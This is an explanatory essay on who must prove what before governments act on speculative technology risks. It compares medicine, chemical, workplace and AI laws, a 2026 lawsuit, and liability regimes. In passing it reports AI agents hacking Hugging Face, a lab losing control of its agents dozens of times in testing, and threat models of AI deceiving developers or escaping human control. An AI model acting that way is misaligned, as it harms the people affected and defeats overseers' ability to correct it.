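# The burden of proof in governing speculative long-term technology risks

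## What a burden of proof is and why new technologies raise the question

A burden of proof is the duty to support a claim when failing to do so leaves some default in place. In court, for example, a person who sues must prove the claim or lose. The same issue arises when people fear that a new technology will cause a harm that has never happened. If nobody can show whether the harm will occur, the technology usually goes ahead. Governments therefore have to settle, deliberately or by habit, who must prove what before anyone acts.

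On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit from developing or deploying new AI models. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the groups accuse the companies of breaking a California law on unfair competition because their AI endangers public health and disrupts people's use of their property, including computers. Some of the groups' evidence concerns things that have happened, such as cyberattacks by AI systems, but they also warn of a permanent loss of human control over the technology, which has not happened. Neither side can show whether it will. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that researchers have found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models and that insiders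 disagree about whether one exists. No court had ruled as of 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

In this debate, loss of control means that AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can correct them or switch them off. Critics also fear mass-casualty misuse, in which someone uses AI to kill on a large scale, for instance with a biological weapon, and extreme concentration of power, in which a few people use AI to replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers have always needed. These risks are speculative, meaning that the harm has not occurred and nobody can estimate its probability from past frequencies. The worst versions are existential risks, which would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The technology behind these risks is real. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician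 used an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Mills reports that the labs' internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field, but that their recent progress has shocked the researchers who build them.

### The parts of a burden of proof

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into parts. One is the burden of producing evidence, which section 110 of the California Evidence Code (1965) defines as the duty to introduce enough evidence to avoid a ruling against you on the issue. This duty can move during a trial. Under section 550 of the California Evidence Code (2010), it starts with the party that has the burden of proof, then lies with whichever side would lose the point if no more evidence came in.

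The duty to persuade is separate from the duty to produce evidence, and it is what most people mean by the burden of proof. Section 115 of the California Evidence Code (1965) defines it as the obligation to establish "a requisite degree of belief" about a fact in the mind of the judge or jury. The standard of proof is how strong that belief must be. A party may only have to raise a reasonable doubt, or it may have to prove a fact by a preponderance of the evidence (meaning the claim is more likely true than not), by clear and convincing proof, or beyond reasonable doubt. Preponderance applies unless another law provides otherwise. Section 500 of the same code makes each party prove the facts essential to its own claim or defence. Under these rules, the nonprofits in San Francisco have to produce evidence first and persuade the judge or jury. If they fall short, the default stands and the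 companies carry on.

The choice of who bears the burden of proof can decide a case by itself. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the parents of a Maryland boy with learning disabilities rejected the education plan his public school district offered and sought repayment of private school fees. An administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents had the burden of persuasion, and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge found the evidence in "equipoise", or evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The U.S. Supreme Court eventually put the burden back on the parents, as the side asking for relief.

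Justice O'Connor remarked in the majority opinion that the evidence is evenly balanced in very few cases. That is probably right about schooling, where teachers and experts can observe the child. It is a much less safe assumption for a technology nobody has built yet, because the evidence that would break the tie may not exist.

The usual reason for placing the burden on the plaintiff, given in a legal treatise that the U.S. Supreme Court quoted, is that the plaintiff generally wants to change the present state of affairs. This reason also applies poorly to new technologies, because releasing a powerful new system and forbidding a company to do something that was previously legal both change the present state of affairs. The Court thought the parents' best argument was that nobody should have to prove facts that only the opponent knows, but rejected it because federal law already let parents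 examine the school's records and obtain an independent evaluation. Members of the public who worry about an unreleased AI model have no comparable right outside a lawsuit, so the argument is stronger in their case.

### Study, restriction and release

People who demand "proof" of a speculative risk often don't say which decision the proof should inform. It could be whether the risk deserves study, whether a government should restrict an activity, or whether a developer may release a particular system. The burden of proof can fall on different parties for different decisions.

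A state legislator who follows the San Francisco case could consistently assign the burden of proof differently in three decisions, because a mistake would have different consequences in each. She might support funding research on loss of control given only a coherent account of how it could happen, since the research is cheap and restricts nobody. Anyone who wanted to cut the funding would then have to explain what is wrong with that account. She might still think that the nonprofits should lose their case. An order halting all new models at five companies would sacrifice a great deal, including whatever good those models would have done, so she would want the people asking for it to prove their case. If one of the five companies then proposed to release a specific model, she could ask the company to show that its safeguards work, since it built the model, can test it, and will profit from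 it.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson illustrates how stakes change the amount of proof people need. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), someone carefully checks a revolver and concludes that it is empty. If another person then points it at their head and asks to pull the trigger, they can reasonably refuse, because a mistake could now kill them even though the evidence has not changed.

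Hansson notes that scientists put the burden of proof on whoever asserts a new phenomenon, which keeps research from following false leads and textbooks reliable. But he thinks it would be irrational and indefensible for a decision-maker to ignore every sign of danger short of full scientific proof. For example, evidence that a chemical harms people may be too weak for a textbook but strong enough to justify changing how industry uses the chemical. Hansson still wants scientists to assess the evidence in essentially the same way, rather than let policymakers interpret raw data as they please, and would change only the required level of proof. Even that is hard to do thoroughly, because toxicology relies on a large body of basic biology that scientists accepted under the ordinary, stricter standard, and nobody can redo all of it.

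Some AI companies have already accepted part of the burden of proof for releasing a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal system for classifying risks, requires the company to put safeguards in place before it releases a model rated "high" risk in an area such as cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, was the first model to reach that rating for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, objected that OpenAI appeared to have left out the safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it needed those safeguards only for models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy. Both sides accepted that OpenAI had obligations to meet before release, but they disagreed about which safeguards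 those obligations included.

Restriction and release are separate questions, even though a rule that requires permission for each release is a restriction. Whoever proposes such a rule has to justify it only once. After that, each developer has to make the case for each model. A release rule also wouldn't cover everything the nonprofits fear. Unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

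### Risk, uncertainty and great uncertainty

How hard a burden of proof is to meet depends on the kind of ignorance people face. Decision theorists say that decisions are made under *risk* when the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, as with dice. Smoking comes close, because there is evidence that a smoker's chance of an early death from the habit is as high as 50%. Decisions are made under *uncertainty* when the probabilities are unknown, or known too imprecisely to use, but the rest of the problem is clear.

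Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, describes a worse condition, *great uncertainty*, in which people may also not know what options they have, what the consequences of each could be, whether they can rely on the experts, or how to value the outcomes. His example is nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. Critics feared that self-replicating nanosystems might replace the human race. Enthusiasts expected cheap solar energy and the revival of people whose bodies had been frozen after death. Nobody knew whether any of these devices would be feasible, or what they would look like. Each camp readily saw the uncertainty in the other's predictions but played it down in its own.

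Hansson argues that risk analysis, which estimates the chance of a nuclear accident or of cancer from a chemical, is little help with speculative long-term technology risks because it requires well-defined dangers. That leaves examining the arguments themselves, including those that rest on the mere possibility of harm.

AI risks differ in how uncertain they are. Cyberattacks by AI systems have happened, so people can count and investigate them. A permanent loss of control is much closer to great uncertainty, and putting a number on it does not change that. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, ABC News reports. The figure is not based on a series of past cases, and "really badly" could cover many different futures. Hansson cautions that when experts give a probability, the possibility that they are wrong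 may be the larger part of the danger from everyone else's standpoint. A court can apply a legal standard such as "more likely than not" to a definite claim about a fact, but under great uncertainty the parties may be unable to state the claim precisely enough for anyone to say what would prove it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for better evidence about a new technology's risks makes the technology harder to control. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in Britain, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still steer it, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are apparent, control has become "costly and slow", in a passage quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*. The later difficulty is largely social. As *Social Control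 of Technological Risks* explains, people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and those with an interest in keeping it obstruct attempts to control it.

The dilemma somewhat weakened early technology assessment, in which experts from the mid-1960s forecast a technology's likely impacts for policymakers. In *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, Urueña (2022) lists the dilemma among the reasons later assessors relied less on prediction, and complains that people often mistake it for a problem to be overcome.

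Whoever carries the burden of proof is likely to lose in a technology's early years, because nobody yet knows its effects. If critics must prove harm, they will tend to fail while the technology is still easy to restrict and succeed only once restricting it has become difficult. If developers must prove safety, they will tend to fail early too, and the public may lose a technology that would have turned out to be harmless. Loss of control over AI would be an extreme case of this dilemma, because by the time the evidence arrived, there might be no means of control left.

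### How a default gets chosen

Someone has to decide who bears the burden at the outset, usually before anyone has argued about the particular technology. The philosopher Paul Thompson defends a "presumptive case" for nanotechnology, which places the burden on those who want to restrict, regulate or moderate it (Thompson 2008, *The Presumptive Case for Nanotechnology*). He sees only two alternatives, a presumption against the technology and a fresh evaluation of every proposed use. People who weighed every option on its merits would have no time for anything else, so in practice they rely on "filters", biases that pick out which cases deserve a closer look. That leaves a choice between a presumption for the technology and one against it.

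Thompson would set the presumption in favour of new technology, for several independent reasons, none conclusive alone. Libertarians want developers to be free to develop new technologies. Utilitarians can point to a long record of technologies that gave people more of what they wanted for less effort. Institutions also weed out many bad ideas before philosophers consider them. In his example, the market, food safety agencies and the threat of lawsuits would all work against a nano-encapsulated, rutabaga-flavoured chewing gum that gives people a rash. Finally, industrial societies already presume in favour of technology, and a campaign to reverse that would take years of effort away from causes that may matter more.

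Thompson reasons that if we start by assuming a new technology has benefits, there is little point in reciting them, and ethicists should spend most of their time on what could go wrong. The question to ask is then "Why not?" Under a presumption against the technology, its advocates would instead give an "endless, repetitious and ultimately numbing recital of benefits." Thompson also holds that anyone with a bias of this kind has a duty to test it from time to time.

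The argument from institutions is the most important one for speculative risks, but it is weaker there than for chewing gum. A rash appears quickly, affects a few people and goes away when they stop chewing. Harms like that give markets and courts evidence to act on. A harm that arrives late, arrives all at once or can happen only once gives them much less, and a market cannot filter a model that its maker has never offered for sale. Thompson grants that the institutions may have gone wrong. His point about the cost of campaigning is a different kind of argument, because it explains why a default is hard to change whether or not the default is a good one.

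A society can also assign the burden of proof differently for different kinds of technology. Thompson objects to case-by-case evaluation because of its cost, but that objection has little force against sorting technologies into a few broad classes, each with its own default. Governments already do this. They generally keep a new medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and works, but they let most new software go on sale without any such test.

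## How law assigns the burden for medicines, chemicals and AI

### Medicines

The US Congress put the burden of proof for new medicines on their makers in two steps, each after a disaster. In 1937 a Tennessee firm dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold the mixture as Elixir Sulfanilamide. More than 100 people died. The firm had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 made companies apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But unless the FDA objected, the application took effect automatically, normally after 60 days, and the company could sell the drug.

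Congress reversed that default in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States. Since then a company has needed FDA approval before selling a new drug, so the drug stays off the market if the agency does nothing. The company must also show that the drug works, with "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations".

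Drug makers can meet this burden because they can collect the evidence gradually. They give the drug to a few dozen people, then to hundreds, then often to thousands, and they stop if it harms too many. A dangerous drug mostly hurts the people who take it, but an AI developer testing whether a very capable model would escape human control could not count on the damage staying inside the trial.

Removing an approved drug is harder than refusing a new one. The FDA normally has to notify the company and offer it a hearing first. The health secretary can suspend the approval before the hearing only on finding an "imminent hazard to the public health".

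### Chemicals

When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, companies were already selling tens of thousands of chemicals, and the act let them continue. A company with a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making it and hand over whatever safety data it had, but did not have to run any tests. If the EPA took no action in that time, production could begin. The EPA could order tests only after finding that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that large amounts of it would reach people or the environment. So the agency often needed some evidence of danger before it could demand more data.

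The EPA's burden was heavier still when it wanted to ban a substance, because it also had to prove that no milder rule would do. In 1989, after ten years of work, it banned almost all asbestos products. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges accepted that asbestos causes cancer, but the act required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" rule that would protect people adequately. The agency had compared a ban with doing nothing, without working out the costs and benefits of the options in between.

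When Congress rewrote the act in 2016, it deleted the "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable. The agency now considers cost only when choosing how to restrict the chemical. It can also order tests more easily, and it must reach a decision on each new chemical before a company may start making it. In 2024, 33 years after losing in court, the EPA used the new law to ban chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that American companies still imported.

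The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, starts from the principle "no data, no market", the title of its Article 5. Anyone who makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance per year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency, and the amount of safety data they must supply rises with the tonnage. The rule also covers chemicals that were already on the market when it took effect, which companies had to register in stages by 2018.

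REACH places less of the burden on companies than its slogan suggests. The agency checks that every registration is complete but examines only some in depth, and a company doesn't have to wait for anyone to agree that its chemical is safe. In the terms of evidence law, the company must produce evidence but does not bear the burden of persuasion. To restrict a substance, the authorities must show an unacceptable risk. Companies bear the burden of persuasion only for listed substances of very high concern, such as some that cause cancer. To keep using one of those, a company must show that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

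### The benzene decision

American courts have also decided how much a regulator must show before it tightens a safety limit. Benzene, an industrial chemical found in petrol, causes leukaemia at high doses. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the amount allowed in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. It had little data on the effects of exposure below ten parts per million, so it reasoned that no level of a carcinogen is known to be safe and set the lowest limit industry could feasibly meet.

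The U.S. Supreme Court struck the limit down in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. Justice Stevens, writing for four justices, held that OSHA first had to show that the existing limit more likely than not left workers facing a significant risk. He wrote that nobody could call a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from drinking chlorinated water significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol fumes significant.

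Stevens allowed OSHA to act without scientific certainty. It could make cautious assumptions and risk protecting workers too much, as long as reputable scientists supported those assumptions. Justice Marshall objected in dissent that the ruling made workers carry the burden of medical uncertainty. OSHA then did the calculations needed to meet its burden and adopted the same limit of one part per million in 1987, seven years after the ruling.

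The decision interprets a workplace safety statute and does not govern AI. But an AI regulator would find the same test harder to meet than OSHA did, because OSHA could extrapolate from workers who had breathed benzene at higher doses. A permanent loss of human control over AI has no past victims to extrapolate from, and reputable scientists disagree about which assumptions to make.

### AI laws in California and New York

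California's SB 53 requires AI developers to disclose how they handle risks, but not to prove that a model is safe. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. As enacted, it covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1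 million per violation.

Under California's SB 53, a company doesn't need anyone's permission to release a model, even if its published plan is thin, as long as it keeps to the plan. SB 53 is an evidence-seeking rule, meaning its main purpose is to produce information about risks. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, presents it as a response to an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's, with the added worry that acting too early may lock in bad policy. The law lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the supporting evidence, and gives officials some power to check.

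How much evidence the state gets depends on what counts as an incident. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model escaped and hurt nobody, the company would have to report it only for another reason, such as the model having deceived its developer in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk. This is a serious gap, since near misses may be the best evidence anyone gets before a disaster. Ziosi also thinks California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

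New York came closer to making developers responsible for the safety of their models. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish and follow a safety plan and report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Ziosi notes that Illinois has since adopted a similar framework.

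### The EU AI Act

The European Union requires more of developers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must supply the arguments if it claims that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission grants an exception, the developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce the systemic risks; protect the model from theft; and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

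These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask for stronger safeguards when its own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, and it can have a model restricted or recalled. Amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 would delay the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but leave the systemic-risk duties in place.

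In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how developers can comply. Developers who don't sign it have to show that they comply in some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused. Signatories decide in advance how much systemic risk they will accept and explain why. They then give the AI Office a report on each model that justifies releasing it, much like a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). They promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

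The developer sets the level of acceptable risk and judges whether its model meets that level. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release. In this respect the European rules resemble American drug law between 1938 and 1962, when a company filed its evidence and could sell the drug unless the regulator objected. The European rules are looser in one way, because the FDA had 60 days to read the application.

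### Federal bills in the United States

Congress had not passed a comparable law by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 1 December, Anthropic's chief executive was again asking the federal government to regulate the leading AI companies (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

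Much of the argument in Washington concerns preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but such an order cannot override a state law by itself. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July. The bill would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

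Anthropic has been circulating its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control.

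Anthropic's leaked draft bill would place the burden of proof on the Commerce Department. The department would have to petition a federal court to suspend a model, and no other agency could suspend one, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. But Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, complained that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

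Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the thresholds came straight from California law. They do, but the draft would use them differently. In California, a risk above those thresholds triggers duties to plan, publish and report, which burden a company little if the fear turns out to be groundless. Under the draft, Commerce would have to prove that such a risk existed and was imminent before it could stop anything.

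### Why "imminent" matters

A long-term risk can be grave and likely without being imminent in the everyday sense of "about to happen". Suppose evaluators find a model that could, over the next two years, help build successors that nobody can control. The harm might be years away, but the last good chance to prevent it might come before the model's release. If Commerce had to wait until the harm was close, the developer might already have used the model to build those successors, or thieves might have copied it.

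"Imminent" has a broader meaning in some other American laws. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated land, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a danger is imminent if the threat exists now, even if its effects come later. The federal workplace safety act covers dangers that could kill or seriously injure someone before the ordinary enforcement process can remove them, so more dangers count as imminent when that process is slower. If courts interpreted an AI law in either way, Commerce could act on some long-term risks. It would still have to convince a judge that the threat already existed, and the developer would have most of the evidence.

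Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's defence that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs guarding against abuse, but that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. Cimino compares it to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz answers that those are ordinary dangers, while mistakes with the most advanced AI may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to take a model down first and argue afterwards, noting that even under workplace safety law a court can issue a temporary order without hearing the other side. He thinks the government has already effectively blocked one model, Anthropic's Fable 5, in a "terrible ad hoc fashion".

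Mowshowitz is right about irreversible harms. The company and its users lose a month if the government wrongly blocks a model for that long, but a later hearing may not be able to undo the harm from a model it wrongly allowed. Cimino's worry about abuse is also reasonable, since Hashim, a critic of the draft, describes Anthropic as the target of "a capricious executive branch". A short block followed quickly by a full hearing would address both concerns, and drug law already takes this approach to imminent hazards.

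Anthropic's draft would also preempt state laws. Hashim writes that the FRONTIER Act would displace laws like SB 53 and RAISE too, but that Anthropic's draft would go further and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Under the draft, Commerce could not define what counts as a safe model or set standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Hashim does think the draft has good rules on company security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the preemption section, and Cimino said it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds.

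### Liability after a harm

After a harm occurs, the injured person normally has to prove their case. In an ordinary negligence claim, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury. Under strict liability, they don't have to prove carelessness but must still show that the company's product or activity caused the harm. Florida's attorney general pleaded both negligence and strict liability when suing OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

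California sued OpenAI on 16 November, after the company's AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a doctrine that lets governments stop activities that endanger the public. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

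Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's own warnings about cyberattacks by AI. Those warnings could help the state in court. But if courts treat a company's public warnings as proof that it foresaw a danger, companies have a reason not to disclose their worries about speculative risks.

The suit also shows how hard it is to prove a case when the other side holds the evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted messages. An injured individual will find it even harder to get this evidence than a state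 with subpoena powers.

A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would remove part of that burden. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published it in July for legislators to adopt. The bill would make developers of the most powerful AI models strictly liable if a model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or causes at least $1 billion in property damage. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, and a developer could not plead that the model "acted on its own". Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, which could be hard if, for example, a terrorist had used both a chatbot and textbooks to make a weapon.

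In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to prove their claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a company's fault caused what its system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

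The EU's new Product Liability Directive retains some of the same ideas. It covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But if the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the defect. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

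The directive helps less with speculative risks, because a company can generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could leave victims to bear the loss if scientists still dispute the danger.

### Harms too large to pay for

Liability can prevent harm as well as compensate for it, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to avoid one. That incentive is limited by the amount the company can pay. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

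Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. A $20 billion safeguard that removes the risk would be well worth the money to society, but it would cost the company more than it expects to lose. Strict liability wouldn't change this, because it makes cases easier to win but doesn't increase the amount the company can pay. A legislature could require insurance, but no insurer could cover $10 trillion either.

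Human extinction would leave no litigants or courts, and after a permanent loss of control over AI, courts might be unable to enforce their judgments. The law can therefore affect such risks only beforehand, when the evidence is weakest.

### The regimes compared

The table sets out who must show what under each regime, including the two proposals that no legislature has passed.

| Regime | Who bears the burden | What they must show | When | Default if they fail |
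|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines since 1962 | Drug maker | Safety, and substantial evidence that the drug works | Before sale | The drug stays off the market |
| REACH registration | Maker or importer | Complete safety data for the tonnage | Before making or importing a tonne or more a year | No sale |
| US chemicals under the 1976 act | EPA | Unreasonable risk, and no less burdensome remedy | Usually after sales begin | The chemical stays on sale |
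| US workplace limits after the benzene case | OSHA | Significant risk, more likely than not | Before tightening a limit | The old limit stands |
| California's SB 53 | AI developer | A published plan, risk summaries and incident reports | At release, at intervals, and after incidents | Fines, but the model can go ahead |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | AI developer | A published plan and incident reports | Throughout, and within 72 hours of an incident | Fines, but the model can go ahead |
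| EU AI Act and Code | AI developer | That it has assessed and reduced systemic risks | Before release and afterwards | The model goes ahead unless the Commission steps in |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department | Foreseeable, imminent risk above the thresholds | Before or after release | The model stays available |
| Negligence | Injured person | That carelessness caused the harm, more likely than not | After harm | The victim bears the loss |
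| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Injured person | That the model caused catastrophic harm | After harm | The victim bears the loss |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Injured person, with help from presumptions | Defect, damage and causal link | After harm | The victim bears the loss |

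## Why ignoring advanced AI risk was long the default

Every AI law described above dates from 2024 or later, more than 70 years after the mathematician Alan Turing warned that machines might one day take control. For most of that time, AI developers could proceed without showing that their work was safe in the long run, and hardly anyone in government questioned this default.

Many people never considered the risk from advanced AI. Some considered it and decided it was too unlikely or too remote to matter, and others accepted that it was real but did little about it. These differences affect the burden of proof, because someone who rejects a risk after considering it has made a claim, and others can ask for the evidence. If nobody has considered the risk, there is no claim to examine, and ignoring it remains the default without anyone having argued for it.

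### Early warnings, 1951 to 2021

Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people, who should expect the machines to take control at some stage. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a more detailed warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of training, draughts-playing programs could beat the people who wrote them. He worried that a machine could act too fast for its operators to understand what it was doing, so that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." He also complained that many people had "pooh-poohed" such dangers because they assumed that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in.

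The idea soon reached a wider public when Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, told Fortune readers that the computer was making an ancient fear more realistic. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". Yet Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, thought human survival depended on building such a machine early.

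In 2008 and 2009, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, convened a panel of leading computer scientists that formally considered the risk. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, by the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reports that members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. They suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". This is the clearest case of experts considering the risk and rejecting it, though they also wanted more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems.

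Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, recalled that warnings about advanced AI had come from outside the field and had seemed alarmist. Within five years a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally learning to see. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how AI could escape human control, and in 2015 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for research on making AI safe and beneficial.

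The US and UK governments both acknowledged the risk from advanced AI without changing the default. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016; passages reprinted in Robotics Law Journal, 2016), the Obama White House's National Science and Technology Council agreed with private-sector experts that AI as capable as a person was at least decades away. It thought that harmful superintelligence deserved some attention but should not be the main driver of AI policy. The UK government went a little further in its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021. It said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" general AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, and promised to assess it, but it required nothing of the companies building AI.

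### From Bletchley to competitiveness

Official attention rose abruptly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May AI professors and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, note that more than 100 professors signed it. That November the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to test such models.

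Governments shifted their emphasis away from AI safety in 2025. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. At the AI summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same week, and the United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name in June. France had called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit.

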